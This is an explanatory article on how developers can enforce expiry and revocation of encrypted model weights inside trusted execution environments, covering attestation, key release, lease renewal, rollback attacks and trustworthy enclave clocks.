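# Enforcing expiry and revocation of model weights inside trusted execution environments

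## What does it mean for model weights to expire or be revoked inside an enclave?

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and a file of them is, for practical purposes, the model. A developer can let customers use a model by keeping the file and answering queries over the internet, or by giving them the file. Confidential computing, a family of hardware features for processing data without letting the machine's owner read it, allows a third option. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and the recipient's computer decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The program that runs in a TEE is called an enclave.

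Because the recipient never holds the decryption key, the developer may be able to make the weights stop working, which is impossible with an ordinary file. Weights expire when permission to use them ends at a limit both sides knew in advance. The developer revokes them by deciding, after delivery, to end that permission.

A bank might receive a sealed model under a 90-day licence. It wants the model on its own premises because it is not allowed to send customer records to an outside service. The licence expires on day 90, but the developer may want to revoke it on day 30, perhaps because the bank has missed a payment or started to resell access. Can the developer enforce the expiry or the revocation if the bank would rather keep the model?

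The bank is invented, but vendors already sell this kind of deployment. In September 2026 the storage company VAST Data launched DataEnclave, a product for running other firms' sealed models on a customer's hardware. *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) lists financial institutions among DataEnclave's intended customers and reports that the product also runs at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Google announced in April 2025 that it would bring its Gemini models to customers' premises in connected and air-gapped versions (Shirodkar, 2025). Cirrascale, a cloud company, now sells both versions. Dell, which supplies servers for the Gemini system, claims that the models stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory.

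### Why an ordinary file cannot expire

A copy of a weights file works as well as the original and runs on any suitable machine for as long as someone keeps it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of openly released models, nobody can recall weights after release. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) write in *OML* that the creator also loses the means to enforce safety rules or charge for use.

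A licence check in the software that runs the model is the obvious way to enforce expiry or revocation, but it fails if the recipient can read and edit that software. Cheng and colleagues describe such a check to show how it fails. Their program takes a query x and a permission token that the owner has signed for h(x), a value computed from x. It returns the model's output, M(x), only if the signature is valid. A recipient who can edit the program can delete this check and run M without a token. They could remove a date check the same way, probably within a few hours.

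They propose entangling the check with the network's arithmetic so thoroughly that removing it would ruin the model. In a TEE, the check can remain a plain if-statement, because a recipient who edits the program no longer gets the key.

### From delivery to the first answer

The developer first encrypts the weights, and the bank can then store the file wherever it likes. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019), an early paper on running proprietary models on untrusted devices, recommended a different key for each pair of device and model, so that one leaked key would not open every copy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a common refinement in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the developer's key management system, encrypts the first.

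Next, the bank's operating system starts the enclave. From then on, the hardware keeps that operating system out of the enclave's memory and switches off debugging tools such as breakpoints. The processor works on unencrypted data inside the TEE and encrypts whatever it sends to main memory. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the manufacturer fuses the keys for this encryption into the chip. The enclave here shares its processor and memory with the host, meaning the bank's operating system, hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), disk and network. Elsewhere, "enclave" can mean a separate component with its own processor, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025).

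Four technologies come up again and again:

- Intel SGX isolates a single process, or part of one.
- Intel TDX isolates a whole virtual machine.
- AMD SEV-SNP does the same on AMD processors.
- NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, from the Hopper generation (the H100) onwards, extend the protected area to the graphics processors on which large models run.

Without the last of these, a sealed model of any size would be a curiosity, since the weights have to sit unencrypted in GPU memory while the model computes. The cost in speed now looks small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its Blackwell Ultra chips, where confidential mode cut throughput per GPU by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the load. (That is the vendor's own benchmark.)

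ANSSI also points out that the enclave's starting code cannot be secret, because the processor needs it unencrypted to run it. Enclaves therefore usually start with a small public loader, which then fetches the encrypted material. This means the bank can read the licence's expiry rule but can't change it unnoticed.

Measurement makes changes to software detectable by computing cryptographic hashes of the software as it loads. Changing one byte of the loader changes its hash. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains how a full machine is measured in layers. Read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure the application, so each stage is recorded before it runs.

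Attestation lets a distant party rely on the measurements, because the hardware signs a statement of which software runs in the TEE and on which platform. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among an attester, which produces the evidence, a verifier, which judges it, and a relying party, which acts on the judgement. They list protecting machine learning models as a standard use, and count the customer among the possible attackers. In the example, the bank's machine is the attester and the developer fills both other roles. For a model on GPUs, the evidence has two parts: a report that the GPU signs with its own fused key, and the measurements from the processor's TEE. The evidence can also cover more than software identity. In an example from VAST Data (2026), a model provider forbids the host to run commands inside the virtual machine. The signed evidence records that restriction, so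 the bank cannot loosen it without failing verification.

Then comes key release. The developer runs a key broker, a service that checks attestation and hands out keys, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the exchange roughly as follows:

1. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
2. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains both the measurements and the new public key.
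3. The enclave sends the document to the broker over a secure channel, which necessarily runs through the host.
4. The broker checks the signature and the measurements, encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.

The public key has to sit inside the signed document. Otherwise the bank could forward a genuine attestation from an honest enclave, attach its own public key, and receive the weights key. Knauth and colleagues worked out this binding for ordinary encrypted web connections in 2018, and *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) treats it as the foundation for releasing any secret to a TEE. The same paper adds that the binding only identifies the program at the other end. The developer still has to decide which programs may receive a key and keep that policy up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the developer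 retires an enclave version because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key legitimately, and exploit the flaw.

The enclave now decrypts the weights and begins to answer queries. Implementations differ on when the encrypted weights reach the device. *Amulet* (2025), a system for users' devices, downloads them only after attestation succeeds, while Birkholz and colleagues also allow for a model that is already on the device and needs only its key.

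### What happens at a restart

Restarting the machine erases everything in the enclave's memory, including the weights key. There are two ways to recover the key, and the choice between them matters.

One option is to make the enclave go through attestation and key release again. VAST Data's virtual machines boot with no keys or credentials and must get them from the model provider's server through attestation. *Offline Model Guard* (2020), a design for mobile devices, keeps the encrypted model on the device and lets the vendor control access by sending or withholding a key. The vendor derives each key for one enclave and one version of the model.

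The other way is sealing, which means encrypting data so that only the same enclave on the same processor can read it after a restart. NCSC, the Swiss cybersecurity centre, says a TEE can use sealing to store state or results temporarily. *MLCapsule* (2018), one of the first designs for running a provider's model on the customer's own machine, relies on it heavily. After attestation, the provider sends the weights to the enclave once, the enclave seals them, and the sealed data stays on the bank's disk for later sessions. The enclave can also seal its own running state, such as a record of how much of the licence the bank has used.

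If the enclave must request the decryption key each time it starts, the developer can refuse any start, but a bank that has lost its network connection cannot restart its model. With sealing, the bank can restart the model whenever it likes without the developer knowing. An air-gapped customer will want sealing because it allows restarts without contacting the developer, but this should worry the developer, who can no longer refuse them.

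### Expiry, revocation and caps on use

The 90-day limit is an expiry. The developer sets it before delivery and can write it into the enclave program or into a signed licence that the program reads. The enclave needs no further message, but it does need a way to tell when 90 days have passed.

Ending the licence on day 30 is a revocation. The enclave cannot detect this alone, however accurate its clock, because the developer makes the decision after delivering the weights. Either the developer must send a message to the bank's machine after delivery, or a message that the enclave expects must fail to arrive.

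A developer might also cap the number of queries or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Cheng and colleagues take this to its limit by requiring separate permission for each query, for technical as well as commercial reasons. They prove, under standard assumptions from learning theory, that a recipient who collects enough authorised answers can train a close imitation of the model. So 90 days of unlimited queries might give away more than the developer intended, and expiry would not undo that. An enclave can enforce a cap without knowing the date, but it needs a count that survives restarts.

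All three withdraw access to a key but leave the encrypted file on the bank's disk and in any backups the bank has made. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that someone may keep such a file for years in the hope that the key leaks or the cipher breaks. "Expired" weights are therefore weights that nobody can currently decrypt, though someone may be able to later.

Refusing to release a key does not affect an enclave that already has it. VAST Data says that when a licence ends, the model provider revokes the entitlement on its own server, which "stops new CVMs from receiving the keys" (a CVM is a confidential virtual machine). NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. So if a developer revokes a model on day 30, a virtual machine that a bank has kept running since day 0 still has the weights in memory and can go on serving the model for as long as the bank keeps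 it running. VAST Data does attest again when a running workload needs another key, which suggests granting permission in short leases that the enclave must keep renewing. If a renewal fails, the enclave program must stop serving and wipe its own copy of the key and the weights.

### What the bank controls

Most writing about confidential computing is about defending against intruders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for instance, recommends it against attackers who have broken into the servers that hold a model. In the licensing case, the adversary already owns the machine, has the administrator's password, and has staff with physical access to the hardware.

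The threat model (the list of powers that a design assumes the attacker has) is therefore broad. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker completely controls every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. For the bank, that includes the operating system, the disk, the network, the power supply and the scheduler that decides when the enclave gets processor time. The bank cannot read the enclave's memory, alter its program without changing the measurement, or forge an attestation. These guarantees hold only while the hardware is secure, and an owner with time and laboratory equipment can attack the chips themselves. The industry consortium that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote aims only to make such attacks economically or logically unviable.

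NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a system that protects confidentiality and integrity but doesn't stop an operator from disrupting a workload by refusing to schedule it or shutting it down. For the usual customer of confidential computing, this means an outage at worst, and the developer in the example doesn't mind if the bank switches the model off. But the bank can also interrupt the workload selectively, which lets it suppress or delay events that the licence depends on without breaking any encryption.

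The enclave therefore has to establish certain facts for itself, and in each case the ordinary source of the fact belongs to the bank.

- Whether permission still stands. The enclave's only link to the outside is a channel through the host. Encryption stops the bank from reading or rewriting the developer's notice of day 30, but the bank can simply not deliver it, or can replay an older message that says all is well.
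- How much time has passed. A program normally gets the date from the operating system. On day 90 the bank can set the clock back to day 10, or it can freeze the enclave between the moment it reads the time and the moment it acts on it.
- Whether its saved state is the latest. Suppose the enclave has sealed a record that the licence ended on day 30. The bank shuts it down and restores the disk from a backup of day 29. The old record is genuine and decrypts without complaint, so the enclave resumes under a licence that is still good. This is a rollback attack.

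A cap on use is exposed to that last trick in the same way, since an old backup also contains an old count.

Cryptography is good at detecting forged messages and records, but much less effective against missing messages and old records. A missing message leaves nothing to check, and an old record still passes every check it passed when it was new. From inside the enclave, a revocation that the bank has blocked is indistinguishable from a month with no revocations or a network failure. If the enclave keeps serving the model when no messages arrive, the bank can defeat revocation by disconnecting the network. If the enclave stops serving it (fails closed), a bank that has done nothing wrong loses a model it has paid for whenever its connection fails.

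## How does revocation work while the recipient stays connected?

The developer can write the enclave program so that the model runs only as long as fresh permission keeps arriving. While the bank's machine can reach the developer, the developer can then revoke the model by no longer sending permission, without having to get a stop order past a hostile host. Blocking the developer's messages wouldn't help the bank, because it would also block the permission the model needs to run.

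How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how often the enclave needs the developer's permission. In the loosest design, the developer releases the weights key once, when the enclave starts, and the enclave needs nothing more until it restarts. Revocation latency, the time between the developer's decision to revoke and the moment the model stops serving, can then run to months. A stricter design gives the enclave a time-limited lease that it must renew, so the latency is usually hours or days. In the strictest design, the enclave requests approval for every query, and the latency can be under a second. However, a stricter design also stops the model sooner when an honest customer loses their connection.

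### Releasing the key once

NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' machines uses Confidential Containers, open-source software that runs each packaged application in its own small, hardware-isolated virtual machine. When the application needs the model's key, an attestation agent inside that virtual machine attests to the key broker and fetches the key.

NVIDIA says that attestation adds no delay to individual requests once the workload is running, and presents this as an advantage. For revocation it is a drawback, because the developer cannot refuse a request that is processed without contacting them.

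*SecureLease* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022), which describes a licensing system for ordinary software, reports the same limit in an Intel SGX feature that loads encrypted program code into an enclave. A server releases the decryption key once, after attestation, and the program can then use the decrypted code indefinitely. The paper concludes that key release alone cannot implement a lease. The lease check has to be part of the protected code and keep running.

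The lease check also has to be in the same enclave as whatever it protects. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the database MySQL. If the vendor moves only the login check into an enclave, the check correctly returns "refused", but the code that acts on the result runs outside, where an attacker can force it down the "accepted" branch. They solve this by also moving an essential function, the query parser, into the enclave. A sealed model meets this condition if the weights, the serving program and the lease check are all inside the same protected area.

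If a developer releases the key on day 0 and wants to revoke access on day 30, it can only refuse the next key request or send a stop order. A bank that wants to keep the model will block the stop order and avoid restarts, so that it doesn't have to request the key again. Revocation can therefore be delayed indefinitely.

### Proving freshness without a clock

Renewal requires both sides to tell new messages from recorded ones. If the broker accepted any correctly signed attestation, the bank could record one while its machine ran fully patched firmware, go back to an older version with a known flaw, and submit the recording at each renewal.

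The standard defence is a single-use random challenge. The broker generates a random number too long to guess, such as 256 bits, and sends it to the enclave. The hardware then signs evidence that contains this number. When the evidence comes back, the broker checks that the number matches its outstanding challenge and marks the challenge as used so that nobody can use it again.

Nobody could have put the number into signed evidence before the broker generated it, so the evidence must be newer than the challenge. The broker doesn't need a clock to check this, only a record of the challenges it has issued and not yet retired. An IETF draft on attestation calls this the challenge/response model and contrasts it with a uni-directional model, in which the machine sends evidence unprompted. That evidence contains no challenge from the verifier, so it often relies on a freshness indicator from an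 outside source.

A challenge proves freshness only to the party that issued it. The broker can now verify that the enclave's evidence is new, but the enclave cannot verify the age of the broker's answer, which arrives through the bank's network. The enclave therefore has to send its own random number and reject any reply that doesn't contain it. Even then, each side can verify only the order of events. A reply that contains the enclave's number is newer than the request, but it could still have spent a month on the bank's disk after the broker sent it.

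### A lease renewal, message by message

Leases are an old tool in distributed computing, where a server lends a machine the use of a file or a lock for a fixed term. Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), in *T-Lease*, adapted them to SGX enclaves on machines whose operators tamper with the clock, and they mention software licensing as a possible use. If the developer adds an attestation challenge to their protocol, renewing a 24-hour lease at the bank could go like this:

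1. The enclave generates a random number, reads its clock, and keeps both in protected memory. It sends the number to the broker with a request for renewal.
2. The broker replies with a fresh challenge.
3. The hardware signs evidence that contains the challenge, and the enclave sends this evidence to the broker.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the measurements and the challenge, then looks up the bank's licence. If the licence stands, it signs a grant that states the length of the lease and repeats the enclave's random number.
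5. The enclave checks the signature and the number. It sets the lease to end 24 hours after the clock reading in step 1, and discards the number so that the same grant cannot work twice.
6. Before each answer, the enclave reads its clock again. If the lease has run out, it stops serving and wipes the key and the weights.

To revoke the model, the developer changes one entry in the broker's records. The broker refuses the next renewal, and the current lease runs out.

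The enclave starts the lease timer when it sends the request. Trach and colleagues have the lease holder start its timer at the same point. If the enclave started the timer when the grant arrived, the bank could let it request a renewal on day 29, hold the signed grant for ten days, and deliver it on day 39 for another 24 hours of use. When the timer starts at the request, that grant expires on day 30, before it is delivered. Any delay shortens the bank's own lease, so an honest bank loses only the time the exchange takes.

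The enclave keeps the clock reading only in memory, so a restart ends the lease and requires a new exchange. This delays a connected customer by a few seconds, but it means the developer doesn't have to rely on any record saved to the bank's disk.

### How long revocation can take

The protocol gives the developer an upper limit on revocation latency, provided the enclave's clock cannot run too slowly. Let L be the length of the lease, and suppose the clock always runs at at least (1 − r) times true speed. If r is 10%, for example, the clock may lose up to six minutes every hour.

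The developer revokes the licence at some true time T. The broker issues no grants after T, so the last grant must answer a request that the enclave sent at an earlier time, s. The enclave stops when its clock has advanced by L since s. A clock running at (1 − r) of true speed takes L/(1 − r) of real time to advance that far, and a faster clock takes less. The model therefore stops no later than s + L/(1 − r), and since s comes before T:

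revocation latency ≤ L/(1 − r)

If the clock may run 10% slow, a 24-hour lease can last up to 24/0.9 hours, or 26 hours 40 minutes. An answer already under way when the lease expires can run slightly past that, unless the enclave checks the lease before every token.

| Length of lease | Accurate clock | Up to 10% slow | Up to 40% slow | Up to 90% slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 h | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 40 min | 10 h |
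| 24 hours | 24 h | 26 h 40 min | 40 h | 10 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 days 19 h | 11 days 16 h | 70 days |

A moderately slow clock does little harm, and the developer can compensate by granting shorter leases. But the limit grows without bound as r approaches 100%. If the clock ran at 1% of true speed, a 24-hour lease would last 100 days, which is longer than the bank's whole licence. If the host can stop the clock after the enclave sends its request, the 24 hours never pass and there is no limit. Setting the clock back repeatedly has the same effect. No choice of L prevents this, so a lease needs a clock that the host can't stop or keep setting back. How easily a host can slow the clock depends on which clock the enclave reads.

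The developer also has to choose how often the enclave renews its lease, separately from how long each lease lasts. An enclave that renews a 24-hour lease every hour always has between 23 and 24 hours left. This lets an honest bank keep using the model through most network outages, but revocation will nearly always take close to the full 24 hours. A developer who needs the model off within two hours has to grant leases shorter than two hours, because renewing a long lease more often doesn't speed up revocation.

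### What T-Lease and SecureLease cost to run

T-Lease is designed for a host that may tamper with the clock, and it measures time with the processor's cycle counter. Trach and colleagues observed that the host has to interrupt the enclave before it can tamper with this counter, so their enclave detects interrupts, tests the counter's speed after each one, and renews the lease before continuing. An interrupt could also arrive between checking the lease and sending a result, so they use an Intel feature called TSX to group the two steps into a single transaction, which the processor cancels if it is interrupted partway through.

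The speed test is coarse enough that, in their measurements, an attacker could slow the counter by about 40% with a good chance of escaping detection, which is why the table above includes a 40% column. They also allow for an attacker who speeds up the clock of the party granting the lease. To cover undetected errors on both sides, they calculate that the granter should treat the lease as 2.64 times as long as the holder does. In their experiments they used a factor of two, as a compromise between security and longer leases, so the system they measured does not cover the worst case they identified. The bank's developer runs the broker on its own premises, so its problem is easier because only the enclave's clock is in doubt.

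Trach and colleagues found that a program ran in the enclave for an average of 15 milliseconds between interrupts, or 650 milliseconds when they gave it real-time priority. If the enclave had to renew its lease after every interrupt, it would renew a nominal 24-hour lease more than 130,000 times a day, even at the longer interval. On a normally configured machine, the developer could then revoke the model within about a second, and a lost connection would stop the model just as fast. If the host suppressed interrupts to avoid renewals, the limit of L/(1 − r) would still apply.

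Trach and colleagues report a runtime overhead of up to 5% in most configurations. Reading the timer took about 30 nanoseconds when no interrupt had occurred, compared with 145 to 220 milliseconds for a trusted platform module, a separate security chip with its own clock. But they had first reconfigured the machines to produce fewer interrupts, which a hostile or busy host would not do. At 1,000 interrupts a second, the holder and granter exchanged about 2,000 messages a second.

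SecureLease is designed to reduce the number of remote attestations, which Kumar and colleagues measured at three to four seconds each on SGX. Some of their test programs made between 10,000 and 500,000 licence checks in under a minute, and attesting separately for just 10,000 checks would take more than eight hours. SecureLease therefore puts a licence service in an enclave on the customer's machine. The vendor's server sends this service a batch of permissions, each good for one execution, and the service gives them out locally. This cut the number of remote attestations by about 99%.

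Batching weakens revocation. The vendor can set a customer's remaining count to zero on its server, but the local service can keep spending the permissions it already has without contacting anyone. The batch size limits how much the customer can do after a revocation, but the customer could spread that use over a long period. Kumar and colleagues keep each batch small for a different reason, which is that an honest customer who has a power cut loses the whole batch. If the local service crashes, the vendor treats every permission in the batch as spent, because otherwise a customer could use one, crash the service on purpose, and get it back.

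SecureLease slowed programs by 41.82% on average compared with running them outside SGX. Little of that slowdown should carry over to a sealed language model, because it comes from splitting a program between an enclave and ordinary memory, on a generation of SGX that left applications about 92 megabytes of protected space. The attestation time is more relevant, but it is trivial for leases of an hour or a day. Four seconds a day is about 0.005% of the time, and the model can keep serving during attestation. Neither team tested a large neural network, but their results give no reason to think that performance would stop a developer from using leases.

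### A lease for model weights: the Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a lease scheme specifically for model weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

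The manifest is a signed file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence required. It is signed by both the model's builder and a custodian, the party that runs the key broker. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest it trusts, because otherwise a customer could write a more generous policy, sign it with its own keys, and present it as genuine. A developer that lets someone else run the broker depends on that party to carry out a revocation by refusing the renewals.

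At start-up, the serving program obtains the weights key through the usual attestation exchange, with a single-use challenge in the evidence. It must then renew its authorisation at an interval the deployer configures. If a renewal lapses, the specification requires the program to stop serving and wipe its key.

Siddique says that whoever deploys the scheme must connect the renewal rule to the program that serves the model and supply "a suitable time source". The latency limit therefore depends on a component that the deployer chooses. He also concedes that the Python code changing its state to "stopped" doesn't establish that a production system has erased the key from memory. Proving erasure is a separate hard problem.

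The test suite's 91 cases cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody of the key while the model runs, and models derived from other models. They fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases, and the reference software passes all 91. Siddique also ran a small demonstration with two requests. The broker released a key to software with the approved measurement and refused it to software with a changed measurement.

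These results concern the logic of the reference code. The demonstration used invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no model and no enclave. The 91 cases use made-up certificate authorities in place of the chip makers' own and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. A pass shows that the code makes the right decision about the inputs it receives, but not that real hardware would produce those inputs or that an enclave on a hostile machine would detect that its lease had run out.

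OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. That is better evidence that key release works, though it comes from the vendor, and Help Net Security reports no comparable test of a lease expiring. The article also points out that a signature is still valid if an attacker makes it with a hardware key extracted from a chip. An attacker with such a key could forge an approved enclave and pass every renewal.

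### Approving every request

If the developer approves each query separately, the enclave no longer needs to know how much time has passed, so the bank gains nothing by stopping the clock. The enclave sends the broker a fresh random number with each request for approval, and answers the query only after receiving a signed approval that contains that number. After a revocation, the bank can still use approvals the broker has already issued, so the developer should limit how many can be outstanding at once. Otherwise the bank could submit 10,000 queries on day 29, collect the approvals, and have the enclave work through them for weeks.

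Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* presents AIGovTool, a prototype close to this design. Mithril Security works on confidential computing, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. In the prototype's scenario, an "AI custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on its own infrastructure but must not get the weights.

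The enclave arrives at the borrower's site without a model. It contacts the custodian's server and attests, the two sides agree on an encryption key, and the server sends the model through the encrypted channel. The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a neural network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, in an SGX enclave. The custodian allotted the user a set number of queries in advance, and before each inference the enclave checked with the custodian's server that the user had queries left. A user who ran out could get no more answers until the custodian unlocked more queries.

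The custodian revokes access by shutting down its own server. The enclave can then no longer get approval, so every further query fails. No stop order has to reach the borrower's machine, so the borrower has nothing to intercept.

Mithril Security's step-by-step workflow, however, seems somewhat less strict than its account of the demonstration. In the workflow, the enclave itself checks that the user is within budget and contacts the custodian's server only when the budget has run out. An enclave built that way could keep answering after a shutdown until it had used up the remaining queries. For a shutdown to take effect immediately, as promised, the enclave would have to check with the server on every query. Mithril Security has published the code, so a developer reusing the design can check which version it implements.

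Shutting down a server to revoke one licence also cuts off every other customer who depends on that server. Because the enclaves cannot distinguish a shutdown from a crash, a fault at the developer's end would switch off the models of customers who have paid. Refusing approvals to one customer would revoke only that customer's licence, and AIGovTool's query budget already provides a way to do this.

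Approving each query does not have to be slow. The enclave can attest once and then send its requests over the same encrypted session, so each answer waits for one network round trip instead of the three to four seconds that a full attestation takes. The round trip is short compared with the time a large language model takes to write a paragraph. The bigger drawback is that the model becomes unavailable whenever the connection or the developer's server fails. AIGovTool is still a proof of concept, built on a framework that Mithril Security no longer maintains, and it ran a small model on a processor without GPUs. It shows that the control logic works, but not how it would perform at the scale of a commercial language model.

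### What suppliers offer

Commercial products are mostly at the loose end of this range. VAST Data says that ending a licence stops the model provider's server from giving keys to new virtual machines. NVIDIA doesn't mention ending permission for a model that is already running in its lists of what its reference architecture does and doesn't protect. The architecture could support a lease, because the attestation agent could repeat its handshake at intervals, but the developer would have to write the serving program to require each handshake and stop when one fails. The application would also have to set up the secure network channel for renewals, since NVIDIA leaves such channels to applications.

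Suppliers have a commercial reason for this restraint. Anjuna sells software for running applications in SGX enclaves. According to its documentation, when a trial licence expires, the software shuts down running enclaves and prevents new ones from starting. When a production licence expires, running enclaves continue, new ones still start, and the software only logs a warning. Anjuna says this is to avoid affecting its customers' own customers. The licence covers Anjuna's software rather than a model, but a model developer worried only about unpaid invoices may well make the same choice. A developer worried about misuse of a dangerous model might decide differently.

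Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic avoid much of the problem by having AWS run the machine instead of the customer. In December 2026 they announced that customers could use Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the building, power and network connection, while AWS deploys, operates and manages the system much as it runs its public cloud (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). One early customer is Akbank, a Turkish bank that must follow local rules on where it keeps data.

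Akbank's position therefore differs from that of the bank in the example, even though both have the model on their own premises. The invented bank has the administrator's password and can freeze the enclave or selectively drop its messages. In an AI Factory, AWS runs the machines and has that kind of control, so Anthropic could end a customer's access through AWS, its business partner. AWS's promise of "zero operator access" is meant to keep its staff from seeing the customer's data. It doesn't cover how quickly Anthropic could withdraw a model, or what would happen if the customer unplugged the network cable first.

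## What clocks can an enclave trust?

A lease needs a clock that the bank can't stop, set back or slow down by much. Whether the enclave has one depends mostly on the type of TEE.

### Dates, durations and late readings

*T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) distinguishes a point in time, such as noon on 31 March, from a duration, such as 24 hours. A lease needs only a duration. The bank's licence also needs only a duration if the developer writes it as "90 days from activation", but a licence that ends on a named date needs the calendar. An enclave can work out the date from one trustworthy calendar reading and a clock that has reliably measured the time since then without a gap.

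A reading can mislead the enclave by being false or by being late. Suppose a time server signs a message that reads "day 89, noon". The bank can't change it to day 60 without breaking the signature, but it can hold the message for a month and deliver it on day 119. The signature is still valid because it covers the message's content, not when it arrives. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), explains that time is unusually sensitive to delay because a reading that arrives a month late is wrong by a month, whereas a late contract is still the same contract.

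As in a lease renewal, a random number in the request lets the enclave reject replies recorded earlier, but the enclave still can't tell how long a new reply took to arrive. It would need its own working clock to measure that delay, and it doesn't have one.

Even when a reading arrives late, the true time can't be earlier than the time the server signed. So a reading from after day 90 proves that the licence has expired, but a reading from day 89 proves only that the licence was still valid when the server signed the reading.

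As Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) point out in *Triad*, the host's operating system can also pause an enclave for any length of time, and the enclave cannot determine afterwards how long the pause lasted. Its memory is unchanged, and it continues with the next instruction. Recent Intel processors can notify an SGX enclave when it resumes that it was interrupted, but the notification is the same whether the pause lasted a few microseconds or a week.

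The enclave also can't treat every interruption as an attack, because the T-Lease measurements showed that interruptions happen all the time. Fernandez and colleagues counted 1,000 interruptions in a little over ten minutes, even after they had tuned a Linux machine to interrupt the enclave as little as possible.

Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) rank clocks for TEEs by how much a hostile host can interfere with them, and *Triad* summarises their four levels. First-level clocks guarantee only that readings never go backwards. Second-level clocks are remote and accurate, but the host can intercept and delay their readings. Third-level clocks are local, and the host can delay them only by interrupting the enclave. Nobody can interrupt or delay fourth-level clocks. A third-level clock is enough for a licence if the enclave checks the time again after each interruption and the clock kept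 running in the meantime.

### The clocks in the bank's machine

**The operating system's clock** gives ordinary programs the date. The operating system counts processor cycles, converts them to seconds, and occasionally corrects the result against a network server. A battery-powered clock on the motherboard keeps the date while the machine is off. However, the bank's administrator can set the operating system's clock to any date.

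Every modern Intel or AMD processor has a **timestamp counter** that starts when the machine powers on and, on recent chips, rises at a fixed rate. It measures durations very finely but resets after a power loss.

First-generation SGX enclaves can't read this counter themselves. They have to ask the operating system, which can return any number. SGX2 enclaves can read it directly, and neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can alter what an enclave reads while it runs without interruption, but they can change the counter when the enclave is interrupted. The processor lets privileged software add an offset to the counter, and a hypervisor can also apply a multiplier, which changes its apparent speed. These controls have legitimate uses, such as keeping a virtual machine's clock steady when it moves to another processor, but they also let a host hide the length of a pause. For this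 reason, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), who put a software version of a security chip inside an enclave in *SvTPM*, decided they couldn't trust the counter even under SGX2.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which isolate whole virtual machines, protect the counter better. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) describes how each guards it against a hostile hypervisor. If the hypervisor offsets the counter while the virtual machine isn't running, TDX detects the change and returns an error when the hypervisor tries to resume the machine. AMD's Secure TSC gives each virtual machine a counter that keeps rising steadily, whatever the hypervisor or other virtual machines do to their own counters. If the bank pauses such a machine for a week, the counter should therefore be a week ahead when the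 machine resumes, and the enclave will detect that its lease has run out.

This matters for sealed language models because they typically run in confidential virtual machines, not SGX enclaves. AMD treats Secure TSC as an optional feature, so the enclave should refuse to serve if the host has left it off. The serving program also has to measure its lease with the protected counter, not with a date from the host. Like any timestamp counter, the protected one doesn't run while the machine is off. Bettinger and colleagues base their description on Intel's specification and a university thesis about AMD's feature, not their own tests, and they caution that researchers are still finding attacks on TEEs of this kind.

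**Intel's former trusted time service.** Intel once offered SGX enclaves a clock for almost exactly the bank's situation. In their 2017 Intel white paper, *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, Cen and Zhang say it was meant for machines with no access to a time server and give media licence expiry as one use.

The clock sat in a separate security engine in the chipset and ran on a battery, so it kept running through a power cut. An enclave couldn't contact this engine directly, so it opened an encrypted session with a special Intel enclave, which had its own encrypted session with the engine. The reply gave the number of seconds since an arbitrary starting point. An enclave could subtract one reading from another to find how much time had passed, but it couldn't work out the date.

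Each reading also came with a reference nonce, a value that changed if someone reset the clock (for instance, by replacing the battery) or if the Intel enclave paired with a different security engine. Two readings with the same nonce came from one clock that nobody had reset in between. If the nonces differed, the enclave could refuse to trust the interval. The one-second resolution was too coarse for Wang and colleagues, who needed milliseconds, but it is more than adequate for a 90-day licence.

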